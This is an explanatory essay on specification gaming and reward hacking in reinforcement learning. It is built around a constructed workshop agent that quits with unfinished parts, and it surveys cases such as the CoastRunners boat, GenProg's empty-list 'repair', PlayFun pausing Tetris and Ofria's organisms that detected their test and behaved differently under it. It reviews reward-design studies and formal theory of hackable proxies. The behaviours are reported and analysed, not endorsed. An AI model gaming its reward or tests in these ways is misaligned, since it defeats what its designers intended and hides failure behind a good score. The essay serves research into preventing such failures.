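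### How experts design rewards

Experts make mistakes of this sort even on very small problems. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observed 30 people designing a reward in one-hour sessions. All had used reinforcement learning in research or passed an in-depth course on it. Seventeen were PhD students and seven were advanced undergraduates.

Their task, called Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the agent's objective is to spend as few of them hungry as possible. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and on each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, as well as the learning algorithm and its settings.

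The right policy was optimal under 83% of the submitted rewards when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but under only 47% when they were in opposite corners. Nearly all the participants (97%) added proxy rewards for intermediate states, although every available algorithm could have learned from the true objective alone.

Booth and colleagues trace the invalid rewards mainly to how participants thought about the four numbers. Most (83%) ranked the states by how good each one was, and only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate. One participant gave 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, which they considered best, 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty, and −1 to being both. An agent maximises the sum of rewards over the whole episode, so even with this reasonable-sounding ranking, its best policy was to stay at the water and drink indefinitely, collecting 0.3 a step while it went hungry.

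A designer could approve the workshop reward in the same way. Five parts on the bench are better than four, and a sixth is a waste of stock, so each judgement about a single bench seems correct. The problem appears only in the totals for whole episodes, which are higher when the agent quits early.

The study's other main finding concerns overfitting. A reward is overfit if it works well with the algorithm and settings the designer tested, but does worse than some alternative reward across a wider range of them. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards for Hungry Thirsty under three discount factors and found almost no correlation between the rankings (0.04 to 0.12, where 1 would mean an identical order). One reward led to about seven times as many hunger-free steps at a discount factor of 0.8 as at 0.99.

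Of the 22 participants whose rewards could be assessed, 15 (68%) had overfit. Each had tried and dropped a reward that clearly beat their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. The threshold for a clear difference was fairly low, at 20,000 hunger-free steps over 5,000 training episodes, or four steps per episode, and a reward could meet it under any of the three algorithms. The 68% may therefore include some mild cases. Other cases were severe. One participant dropped a reward that scored 138,092 in favour of one that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm.

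Overfitting could also hide the fault in the workshop's reward. Without discounting, finishing and quitting earn the same return, so a designer whose algorithm happened to settle on finishing would approve the reward. If someone later changed the discount factor to 0.99, quitting would become the better policy even though the reward hadn't changed.

Hungry Thirsty has no target count and no stop action, so the study is evidence about how people design rewards in general. It examines design by trial and error, which is common. In a separate survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of 24 experts had designed their most recent reward this way.

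Some later work tries to get designers to compare whole episodes. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) tested a score for how well a reward's ranking of episodes agrees with an expert's. In an 11-person study that again used Hungry Thirsty, seeing the score raised participants' success at picking effective rewards by 41%. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), Muslimani, Du and colleagues had 11 practitioners tune eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. Everyone saw 15 pairs of video clips and the total reward their weights gave each clip, and six also saw the agreement score. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The groups were so small that the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

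The score depends on which clips are compared. If every clip shows someone finishing the parts they begin, a count reward could get a high score. Comparing a clip of an agent that starts five parts and quits before finishing them with a clip of an agent that finishes all five would expose the fault. Muslimani and colleagues took their clips from agents trained on a variety of rewards, so such a clip was more likely to turn up.

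### Leaving the design to a language model

Automated reward design helps with part of the problem, but a language model that writes a reward in a single attempt can make the same kind of mistake as a person. In the key-and-door puzzle from Wang and colleagues, one generated reward gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward, with no limit on the total. The agent learned to walk in circles and solved the puzzle about 5% of the time.

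Eureka, an earlier system, adds a feedback loop. A language model writes several rewards, the system trains an agent on each, and the model revises the best one using numerical results such as the success rate. The Reward Design Agent, from Lee and colleagues, also uses a model to analyze videos of the trained agents. It splits the instruction into subtasks, scores each one from the video, and rewrites the reward to address any failures.

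Lee and colleagues measured success with each benchmark's own test. They measured "alignment" by having a language model rate how closely the videos matched the instruction.

| Source of the reward | Tabletop: alignment | Tabletop: success | Humanoid: alignment | Humanoid: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, with intermediate rewards | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 |
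| Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

Both automated systems beat the human-written rewards. They differ little on the 12 tabletop tasks, but on the four humanoid tasks Eureka often succeeded in ways the instruction ruled out. For example, its humanoid was told to push a package gently to a target but threw it there instead. The success rate counted the throw as a delivery, so Eureka had no information prompting it to correct the reward. In a test on two tasks, adding the video analysis to a Eureka-style loop raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82, which suggests that watching the behaviour explains most of the gap between the two systems.

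Two things limit how far this carries over to counts. The alignment ratings come from a language model, which may miss the same faults as the model that revised the reward. The method also can only correct faults that are visible in a video. It would probably catch an agent that stops with five blanks untouched, provided the instruction required finished parts, but it could easily miss a hole drilled a millimetre too narrow in each of five parts that look complete.

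## Which recorded cases of specification gaming resemble this one?

In the recorded cases closest to the workshop example, some programs earned their reward by doing almost nothing, such as returning an empty list instead of a sorted one. Others kept repeating whatever earned reward and never completed the task. No recorded agent stopped because a count had reached its target, so each case matches the example only in part.

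### Where the cases come from

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, began the public list *Specification Gaming Examples* in 2018 with 30 entries, mostly taken from earlier lists. Anyone can submit a case through a web form. Krakovna keeps those that fit the definition of specification gaming and leaves out results that are merely surprising. A 2024 copy of the list has 62 entries.

In their 2020 article, Krakovna and colleagues used the list to examine the causes of such behaviour, including shaping rewards that change which policy is best, incomplete descriptions of the desired outcome, errors in rewards learned from human feedback, and simulator bugs.

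Fourteen of the 62 entries cite *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018). Digital evolution makes random changes to a set of candidate solutions and copies those that do best, often according to a score called a fitness function. The organisers of the collection asked researchers in the field for anecdotes, received 90 and published 32.

Dharna and colleagues' August 2026 collection is a sequel that covers other kinds of machine learning. Of its 26 accounts, 16 are new and come from the researchers involved, and the rest come from papers, interviews and other public sources. The collection mostly leaves out tests staged to provoke bad behaviour. It also includes successes, such as new strategies in Go and poker.

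These collections can't show how often specification gaming happens. Nobody recorded how many training runs went as intended, or how many had a flawed reward that no agent exploited, so the 62 entries could have come from a few hundred projects or from many thousands. The collections also overlap, and the racing boat, for example, appears in three of the four.

People who collect these cases also favour good stories. Krakovna attributes some of the list's popularity to its being fun to read, and an agent that starts five parts and quits is dull to read about. Such an agent is also easy to mistake for one that needs more training. The absence of this behaviour from the collections is therefore only weak evidence that it is rare.

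### Programs that do too little

GenProg repairs faulty software by evolution. It makes random edits to the code, runs a set of tests on each edited version, and copies the versions that pass the most tests. MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a faulty sorting program, using tests that checked whether the output was in sorted order. According to Weimer (2013), in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, a talk by one of GenProg's developers, its fix was to "always output the empty set". For an output of $n$ numbers, the tests required

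$$y_1 \le y_2 \le \dots \le y_n$$

which an empty list satisfies automatically, because it has no two numbers to compare.

The sorting tests checked whether the numbers were in order but not whether any were missing, though a correct sort must return all of them. The workshop reward has the opposite gap, since it checks how many parts there are but not their condition. Weimer reports that adding more tests in the sorting case led to a better repair.

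GenProg made a similar repair to a small web server. The server had a security hole in the feature that accepts data from users, and its five tests did not cover legitimate uses of that feature. GenProg removed the feature. After the researchers added a sixth test, GenProg produced a high-quality repair. In other experiments, the tests limited processor time to catch programs that ran forever, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, because sleeping uses no processor time. Lehman and colleagues report that changing the fitness function or banning certain behaviours eventually led GenProg to working programs.

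A proper repair of the sorting program would also have passed every test. GenProg returns a version that passes them all, so the outcome depended on which passing version it found first, and deleting the output was probably a much smaller change than correcting the algorithm. In the undiscounted workshop, leaving the work undone also scores as well as finishing it, and is again the easier solution to find.

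Weimer suggests asking whether an empty program could pass any given test. This question would have revealed the flaw in the sorting tests but not the one in the workshop reward, since an empty bench earns nothing. The workshop's designer would need to ask what is the least work that earns the full reward, which is opening five parts and leaving them untouched.

Two cases involving height also show a program doing less than its designer wanted. Peter Krcah evolved simulated creatures to jump, scoring them by the highest point their centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but some produced a tall tower that scored well without moving. In a robotics task, the designers wanted an arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for raising the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the block over instead. Krakovna and colleagues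 suggest also requiring the top face to be above the bottom one, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block.

The Minecraft agent that collected rewards for items it had not crafted comes closest to treating an unfinished part as finished. Whether an agent learned this trick depended on how its training began. OpenAI first trained a model to imitate videos of people playing, and agents that started from this general model learned the trick. Dharna and colleagues report that agents did not learn it if they started from a version trained only on the first few minutes of play, when people reliably craft basic tools. The researchers suspected that this version was more likely to craft things properly. A workshop agent that began by imitating a careful worker might likewise finish its parts at first, although it would still get more reward from a discounted target count by leaving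 them unfinished.

### Programs that avoid going on

PlayFun, a program that plays old Nintendo games, comes closer to premature stopping. It finds values in the game's memory that tend to rise in a recording of a person playing, then searches for button presses that make those values rise further. In *Tetris*, PlayFun never cleared a line. Just before the piece that would have ended the game, it paused play and never resumed.

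In another game, *Bubble Bobble*, PlayFun also paused when its prospects looked poor. It waited for about a thousand frames until its search found a promising sequence of moves, then resumed and killed three monsters. This fits the general rule for stopping, since PlayFun resumed when it found a continuation that scored better than waiting, and in *Tetris* it found none. A few values in memory, such as the position in the music, keep rising during a pause, so waiting may even have counted as slight progress. The developer considered banning the pause button but was reluctant, and there is no record of a fix.

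The Go case is similar but much less well documented. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, a reimplementation of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, learned to pass forever when passing was allowed. The entry does not give the reward, so it is unclear whether the program was gaming it by winning or drawing games this way, or was losing and had failed to learn. Forbidding passes would presumably end the behaviour, but players also use passes to end a finished game, just as a workshop agent needs some way to stop when the work is done.

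The list includes an agent that killed itself at the end of Level 1 of the Atari game *Road Runner* to avoid losing in Level 2. *Trial without Error*, the 2017 paper by Saunders, Sastry and colleagues that reported the original experiment, studied how to stop an agent from making disastrous mistakes while it learns. They counted any death on Level 1 as a disaster. For the first 4.5 hours of training, a person watched every frame and replaced any action that was about to cause a death. A classifier trained on the person's decisions then took over.

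With blocking, deaths fell from about one every 200 frames to one every 10,000. Saunders and colleagues also tried penalising deaths without blocking them, but deaths did not appear to be falling to zero, even though the penalty was larger than the highest return the agent could earn. Neither method singled out deliberate deaths, so the results don't show how well either would prevent an agent from quitting on purpose.

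### Programs that never finish

The best-known case of the opposite behaviour is the boat in the racing game *CoastRunners*. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes it first-hand. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, but not directly for progress around it. OpenAI's researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect finishing the race.

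The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly hit three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% more than human players. OpenAI proposed several remedies, including imitating human players, having people rate the agent's behaviour, and inferring a sensible reward from many similar games. The account does not report retraining the boat with any of them.

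Dharna and colleagues point out that the fault depended on the course as well as the score. Without the lagoon, or with the targets in different places, the agent would probably not have learned to circle. If each target could be hit only once instead of reappearing, the total points would have been limited, and circling in the lagoon would have stopped earning any.

A small change to the workshop shows how an open-ended count affects the decision to stop. Suppose the agent earns 1 as soon as it opens each part, stock never runs out, and the episode has no time limit. With a discount factor of 0.99, opening a new part at every step returns

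$$1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.99} = 100$$

while stopping returns nothing further, so the agent should never stop. It should not finish anything either. The three steps needed to finish a part would delay all the later rewards and lower the return from 100 to about 97. Both a target count and an open-ended count can therefore leave every part unfinished. The target count leaves five open parts and an agent that has quit, while the open-ended count leaves an ever-growing pile and an agent that is still working.

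Agents in *StarCraft II* combat tasks exploited an open-ended reward in a similar way. The designers wanted the agents to cooperate to defeat an enemy team, and rewarded them for damage to the enemy's health or shields. The shields of one enemy race, the Protoss, regrow over time. The agents let these shields recover and damaged them again instead of killing the Protoss units when they could. The researchers later patched this, though Dharna and colleagues do not describe what they changed.

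Animals can respond to open-ended rewards in the same way. In a widely retold story, trainers at a marine institute in Mississippi gave their dolphins a fish for each piece of litter they brought from the pool. One dolphin, Kelly, hid paper under a rock, tore off small pieces and traded each one for a fish. The reward depended on the number of pieces, so Kelly could get more fish without removing more litter. The usual version of the story includes no change to the reward.

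Repetition is common in the collections. Besides the boat, at least six entries in *Specification Gaming Examples* describe it:

- A soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball vibrated against it.
- A simulated cyclist rewarded for progress towards a goal rode in circles around it.
- An agent playing *Elevator Action* stayed on the first floor and killed the first enemy over and over.
- A pinball agent nudged the table so that the ball kept triggering the same high-scoring switch.
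- A *Q\*bert* player lured an opponent off a cliff in an endless loop, earning an extra life each time.
- An agent playing *Montezuma's Revenge* used a bug to stay in a treasure room and collect unlimited points.

Many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition on *NetHack*, a dungeon game that agents almost never win, behaved much like the *Elevator Action* player. They stayed on the early levels and killed monsters instead of going deeper.

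Some open-ended rewards are easier to repair. An agent playing *Pokémon Red* earned a reward whenever the screen looked different enough from those it had already seen. The designer hoped this would make it explore, but it stayed in the starting town, where moving water, flowers and characters kept producing new images. Raising the threshold for what counted as new removed these rewards, and the agent then explored the rest of the map.

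### Does the kind of count predict the behaviour?

On the workshop arithmetic, a target count encourages stopping and an open-ended count encourages repetition. The table compares this pattern with the main cases.

| Case | Method | What earned a reward or a high score | Could it keep growing? | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting repair | Evolution | Passing tests | No | Returned nothing |
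| *Tetris* | Search | Rising values in memory | Yes | Paused forever |
| *Road Runner* | Reinforcement learning | Points in the game | Yes | Died on purpose |
| Go | Reimplementation of AlphaGo | Not recorded | Unknown | Passed forever |
| *CoastRunners* | Reinforcement learning | Hitting targets | Yes | Circled |
| *StarCraft II* | Reinforcement learning | Damage | Yes, while shields regrew | Let shields recover |
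| Dolphin | Animal training | Pieces of litter | Yes | Tore up paper |

The cases support the link between open-ended counts and repetition. The boat, the *StarCraft II* agents, the dolphin, the soccer robot and the pinball agent all repeated an event that earned a new reward each time. The cases offer almost no direct evidence about target counts, because none of the programs that did too little had a target count. The sorting repair comes closest, since its score could not rise once every test had passed.

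*Tetris* doesn't fit the pattern. PlayFun stopped even though its score could keep rising, probably because it could lose what it had gained. It evaluated a sequence of moves by comparing the game's memory before and after, and losing the game would reset many of the values that had risen. The boat, by contrast, kept the points for every target it hit, whatever happened next.

The workshop reward is more like PlayFun's score than the boat's in that it depends on the state of the bench when the agent stops, so the agent can lose it by continuing. As with partial credit, both that risk and the kind of count matter. The sorting tests, the Lego reward and the score for jumping also measured a state or a result, and each could be satisfied without doing the intended work.

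*Road Runner* looks like another exception, but the list's explanation is probably incomplete. Atari players normally keep the points they have earned, so avoiding a loss in Level 2 would not by itself make dying in Level 1 worthwhile. Dying would make sense if it let the agent replay Level 1 with its next life and score more there than in Level 2. In that case the agent was repeating a high-scoring part of the game, much like the boat.

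Rewarding an event doesn't always lead an agent to repeat it. The cyclist could gain reward by riding in circles because it was rewarded for approaching the goal and not penalized for moving away. The level generators that reward an agent for moving closer to a target also penalize it for moving further away, so without discounting, a full circle would yield no net reward.

The methods in the table also affect how much each case reveals about a reinforcement learning agent. GenProg and Krcah's creatures relied on evolution, and PlayFun used search. None of them had a discount factor that made finishing less valuable than stopping. These cases show that a loophole existed and that an automated search could find it, but not that a reinforcement learning agent would have learned the same behaviour.

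There is some evidence that different methods find similar loopholes. In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved creatures for speed, and some grew tall and fell over. Later, a reinforcement learning agent that could redesign its own body grew very long legs and fell forward to reach its goal. Dharna and colleagues conclude from such parallels that reward hacking is not specific to one kind of algorithm.

### Is each loophole easy to close?

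The fix for many of these faults seems obvious once the behaviour is known. A sorting test can check that no numbers are missing, and a workshop reward can count only finished parts. A sceptic might conclude that specification gaming is just careless mistakes.

Krakovna answers that people often react this way to a single example, but the approach looks much less convincing after fifty. Any one loophole can seem obvious in hindsight, but a designer writing a new reward has to anticipate loopholes that no agent has found yet. Lehman and colleagues make a similar point about hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate, after an event, how predictable it was.

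Some fixes also created new loopholes. In one experiment, Charles Ofria wanted to prevent digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop copying themselves when those inputs appeared.

Ofria then made the test inputs match those in the normal environment. Certain tasks sped up the organisms' copying, and the organisms began performing these tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of getting through the test, and could copy itself faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates in the normal environment and removing any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

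Other repairs worked at the first attempt. In another evolution experiment, simulated agents had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The researchers always alternated food and poison, so the agents evolved to eat every other object without looking at it. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem.

Krakovna's reply is therefore strongest for rewards that nobody has tried yet. A designer who has already found five untouched blanks on the bench knows which fault to repair. The collections can't show how often such a repair creates another loophole, because they don't record every repair.

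Krcah's jumping experiment shows how easy it can be to miss a new loophole. To stop motionless towers from scoring well, Krcah changed the score to measure how far a creature's lowest block rose from the ground. Some of the next creatures were extremely tall, and their jumping scores were almost ten times higher. Watching them revealed that they were falling over instead of jumping. Each had a heavy head on a long pole, and its foot swung high into the air as it toppled.

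## What does the theory of misspecified rewards say about it?

Like almost any proxy, the workshop reward ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. The theory helps explain when training will lead an agent to the worse of the two. It also identifies an accounting mistake with shaping rewards that can make an agent quit early even when the main reward counts only finished parts.

### When a proxy reverses the designer's ranking

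Joar Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy $\pi$. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

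If there is no such pair, the two rewards are *unhackable*.

We can apply this to the five-part example by taking the true reward to be 1 for each finished part, received when the agent stops. With a discount factor of 0.99, opening five parts and stopping returns 0.951 on the proxy (the count reward) and 0 on the true reward, while finishing all five returns 0.818 and 4.09. The two rewards rank these behaviors in opposite order, so the count reward is hackable.

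Without discounting, both policies return 1 on the proxy, and a tie doesn't meet the definition. But the definition is met if the proxy reverses the true ranking of any two policies in the set. Suppose an agent finishes all five parts and then, one time in ten, opens a sixth before stopping. Its expected proxy return is 0.9, while an agent that quits with five open parts gets 1, even though the first agent delivers five finished parts and the second delivers none.

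A proxy reward can sometimes leave things out safely. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a household robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean, where the owner values each room at 1. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. Roughly, an omission is safe if everything left out matters no more in total than any single thing the proxy includes. A count reward fails this test because it leaves out finishing, the only thing the workshop's designer wants.

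### How rare unhackable proxies are

A proxy can be unhackable in two uninteresting ways. It can be *equivalent* to the true reward, meaning that it ranks every policy in the same order, or *trivial*, meaning that it gives every policy the same return. The undiscounted count is trivial, for example, if every agent under consideration stops with exactly five parts on the bench. It then returns 1 for all of them, so it can't reverse any ranking or give the agents anything to learn from.

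The main theorem of *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* is that these are the only ways if the set of policies contains an open set. Roughly, this means the set includes some policy along with every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to it. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and at least two but finitely many actions, that every state is reachable, and that the reward depends only on the current state and action. The workshop fits these assumptions if its stock is limited and the state records each part's progress.

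The set of all policies contains an open set. So does the set of policies whose proxy return is within a fixed margin of the best, and so does the set of policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state. The theorem therefore still applies if a designer considers only well-trained agents, or only fairly predictable ones.

This is because expected return is linear in a policy's *visit counts*, which record how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Each reward function defines the direction in the space of visit counts that raises its return fastest. Unless the proxy and the true reward point in the same direction, some small step raises one return and lowers the other. In the discounted workshop, an agent might reach five open parts, then stop half the time and otherwise finish them all. If its chance of stopping rises to 60%, its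 proxy return rises from 0.88 to 0.90, while its average number of finished parts falls from 2.5 to 2.

The count reward can avoid reversing the designer's ranking when the set of policies is finite. For example, a careful worker who always finishes one part before opening the next and stops after a fixed number of parts, from zero to five, has six possible policies. The reward is zero for the five that stop short and positive for the one that finishes five parts, so it never ranks a worse policy above a better one, but it doesn't distinguish one finished part from four.

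This no longer holds if the worker can act at random. A worker who walks away from the empty bench half the time, and otherwise finishes five parts, earns an undiscounted proxy return of 0.5 and delivers 2.5 parts on average. A worker who reliably finishes four earns 0. The proxy ranks the first worker higher even though the second delivers more parts on average and neither ever leaves a part unfinished.

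Skalse and colleagues also proved that every true reward has a non-trivial, non-equivalent, unhackable proxy on a finite set of policies, as long as at least two of the policies have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) showed that the theorem also needs the visit counts not to all lie on a single line. With only two policies, for example, any non-trivial proxy must rank one above the other. If the true reward does too, the proxy is either equivalent to it or reverses its ranking, which makes the proxy hackable.

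A reward can be hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition even when the designer would be happy with its best policy. The repaired reward, which gives the agent 1 for stopping with exactly five finished parts, is an example. Its best policy is to finish all five, but it is hackable because the worker who walks away half the time still earns more than the one who reliably finishes four. A reward that counts open parts is also hackable, and its best policy delivers nothing. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking. To predict premature stopping, a designer needs to know which policies training is likely to reach.

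A faulty simulator can also make stopping early score higher than finishing, even when the reward is adequate. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* is mainly about this problem. Suppose the agent earns 0.3 for stopping with five open parts, 1 for stopping with five finished ones, and nothing if any part breaks. If finishing takes 15 steps and each has a 2% chance of breaking a part in reality, finishing returns 0.74 on average, which is better than stopping early. If the simulator sets that chance at 10%, finishing returns only 0.21, and an agent trained there does better by stopping early.

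### Why the true return can rise and then fall

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, by Jacek Karwowski and colleagues, uses the same visit counts to explain what happens during training. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. The possible points form a convex solid with flat faces, usually in many dimensions, and every corner is a policy that never acts at random. The proxy and the true reward are two directions in this space, and the angle between them measures how far they disagree.

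Training moves the policy roughly in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest. If the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees and training starts inside the solid, the true return also rises at first. Eventually the policy reaches a face and cannot continue straight. It then moves along the face in a direction that still raises the proxy return but may lower the true return. Each further face changes the direction again. The proxy return also rises more and more slowly for a given amount of movement, which makes a fall in the true return more likely late in training.

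To find out how often this happens, Karwowski and colleagues generated small artificial environments of four types: grids, grids with a cliff, random networks of states, and branching trees. They drew pairs of reward functions at random and treated one of each pair as the true reward. They blended each pair in different proportions to make ten proxies, some close to the true reward and some far from it. They computed policies at different strengths of optimisation and measured the drop in true return, which is the highest true return at any strength minus the true return at full strength.

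The true return fell in 19.3% of the experiments, which produced 30,400 data points in all. This is good evidence that the true return can fall in many kinds of environment, but it doesn't show how often this happens with real designers, because they don't choose their rewards at random. They may do better than chance by thinking about the task, or worse if they leave out something essential every time.

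Karwowski and colleagues found that the effect was less severe for short-sighted agents, those with low discount factors. This finding doesn't carry over to the workshop, where a lower discount factor makes quitting early more attractive relative to finishing.

### Does premature stopping follow this curve?

Premature stopping can follow the same curve, although it doesn't have to. The table gives three stages an agent in the discounted workshop might pass through. The figures are calculated for the constructed example and assume the agent always works on its oldest unfinished part.

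| Stage of training | Expected proxy return | Average number of finished parts |
|---|---|---|
| Opens, works and stops with equal probability | 0.014 | 0.07 |
| Never stops before the fifth part or opens a sixth, but otherwise still acts at random | 0.90 | 1.3 |
| Opens five parts and stops | 0.951 | 0 |

In the middle stage, the agent has learned that stopping too soon loses it the reward. It has not yet learned that working on a part has any disadvantage, so it still takes a working step about half the time and finishes some parts by accident. Further training removes those working steps, and the agent no longer finishes any parts.

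This order of learning is plausible because learning to reach five parts raises the proxy return by nearly 0.9, while learning to skip the work adds about 0.05. An algorithm that follows the largest gain would probably learn to reach five parts first. During nearly all of the improvement, a designer watching the run would see both the reward and the number of finished parts rise, and might reasonably conclude that the reward was working. Skalse and colleagues warn about a similar situation, in which simple behaviour early in training does well on the true reward and leads people to trust the proxy.

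For other agents, the true return would follow a different curve. An agent that first imitates a careful worker starts with five finished parts, so its true return can only fall. An agent that learns to avoid work before it learns to reach five parts may never finish any. Without discounting, the agent gains no reward by moving from the second stage to the third, so the number of finished parts could stay the same or drift. A designer who never sees the true return rise and then fall therefore can't rule out premature stopping.

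Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule for when to stop training, which requires an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The rule stops training once the proxy return is rising too slowly, relative to the change in visit counts, for further training to be safe under every true reward within that limit. In their experiments, the rule prevented every fall in the true reward but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the designer underestimates the angle, the guarantee no longer holds.

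In the workshop, stopping training at the second stage would leave the agent finishing an average of 1.3 parts, when the designer wanted five. The agent finishes those parts only because it hasn't yet learned to avoid the work, and it wouldn't learn to finish the rest no matter where on this path training stopped.

### More optimisation and more capable agents

In 2022, Alexander Pan and colleagues published an early experimental study of how optimisation interacts with a flawed reward. They wrote proxy rewards by hand for several environments and checked whether optimising them led to reward hacking. According to *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, it did in five of nine settings. The proxy and true returns could rise together until the true return suddenly collapsed while the proxy return kept rising. An earlier study of Atari games had found similar collapses with rewards learned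 from human feedback.

Sudden changes are hard to predict because reinforcement learning often settles on a policy that is not the best available. A better algorithm, or more training, may then find a completely different policy. In one case, when researchers improved the optimisation for a simulated running robot, the robot began to cartwheel and beat previous scores by so much that it broke the simulator.

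Later work supports the general pattern, but not a rule that stronger optimisation always makes things worse. About four in five of the experiments by Karwowski and colleagues showed no fall in performance, even with optimisation at full strength. A 2023 study by Gao and colleagues trained language models against a learned reward that imitated a more trusted "gold standard" reward. As Karwowski and colleagues summarise it, performance on the gold standard rose and then fell, but this effect was weaker when the learned reward came from a larger model or more data. A better reward can therefore offset some of the danger of stronger optimisation.

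More data would not improve the workshop count, which already measures the number of parts perfectly. Its fault is that it counts parts whether or not they are finished. A more capable agent would reach the third stage sooner and more reliably under this reward, or finish the parts sooner and more reliably if it were rewarded for finished parts.

### Shaping rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

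Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of shaping reward that leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer chooses a *potential* $\Phi(s)$, which is a number for each state, and adds

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

whenever the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$. The potential can be any function of the state. Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse, that any other kind of added reward for moving between states can change the best policy in some environment, apart from simply rescaling the original reward.

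Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of university slides about the theorem, sets out the proof. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. With the shaping reward, it becomes

$$Q^*_{\text{shaped}}(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

The amount subtracted depends on the state but not on the action, so the best action in each state stays the best.

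The slides use a simplified version of the task in which a simulated cyclist rode in circles to show why the subtraction matters. With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the route, the agent gains 3 for each step forward and loses those gains on the way back, so circling earns nothing extra. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, with discounting, the shaping rewards around a circle needn't add up to exactly zero. The theorem guarantees only that circling never becomes more advantageous than it was under the original reward.

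Counts can work well as potentials. Klassen describes an experiment by Ng and colleagues in which an agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to a goal. The potential was based on an estimate of how many steps remained, so it increased with the number of flags collected.

Under the theorem, shaping preserves the best policy even if that policy is bad. If the workshop's main reward is the discounted count and the designer adds a correct shaping reward for finishing parts, the agent may finish a few more parts during training, but its best policy is still to open five and stop. Shaping can do more in the undiscounted workshop, where finishing and quitting have equal returns. It can't break that tie, but it can affect which of the two policies the agent learns first.

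### Charging the agent when it stops

The theorem needs an extra condition when episodes end. Marek Grześ worked it out by adding up the shaping rewards over a whole episode, as Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, explains. If the episode runs from state $s_0$ to a final state $s_N$, the total is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \gamma^i\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{i+1}) - \Phi(s_i)\big] = \gamma^N\,\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

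The potentials in between cancel, like the intermediate distances in the level generators' reward. The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same whatever the agent does, so it cannot affect the agent's choices. The final term can, because the agent's actions determine both where and when the episode ends. Setting the potential of every final state to zero removes this term and restores the guarantee. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains intuitively that shaping subtracts each state's potential on the next move, but the last state has no next move, so its potential is never subtracted.

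Suppose the workshop's designer has repaired the main reward so that the agent earns 1 for stopping with exactly five finished parts. The workshop has stock for only five parts, and rewards are not discounted. To encourage the agent to start, the designer adds a shaping reward whose potential is the number of open parts. The agent then earns 5 for opening five parts but loses 1 for each part it finishes, because a finished part is no longer open.

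When the agent stops, the episode moves to a final state with a potential of zero. Stopping with five open parts should therefore give a shaping reward of $0 - 5 = -5$, which cancels what the agent earned by opening them. If the designer's code leaves out this penalty, the agent keeps the reward of 5.

| Reward | Return for quitting with five open parts | Return for finishing all five |
|---|---|---|
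| Finished parts only | 0 | 1 |
| With shaping, and a charge for stopping | 0 | 1 |
| With shaping, but no charge for stopping | 5 | 1 |

The missing penalty makes quitting five times as rewarding as finishing, even though the main reward is sound. This is a second cause of premature stopping, separate from the target count, and a designer who checked only the main reward would not find it.

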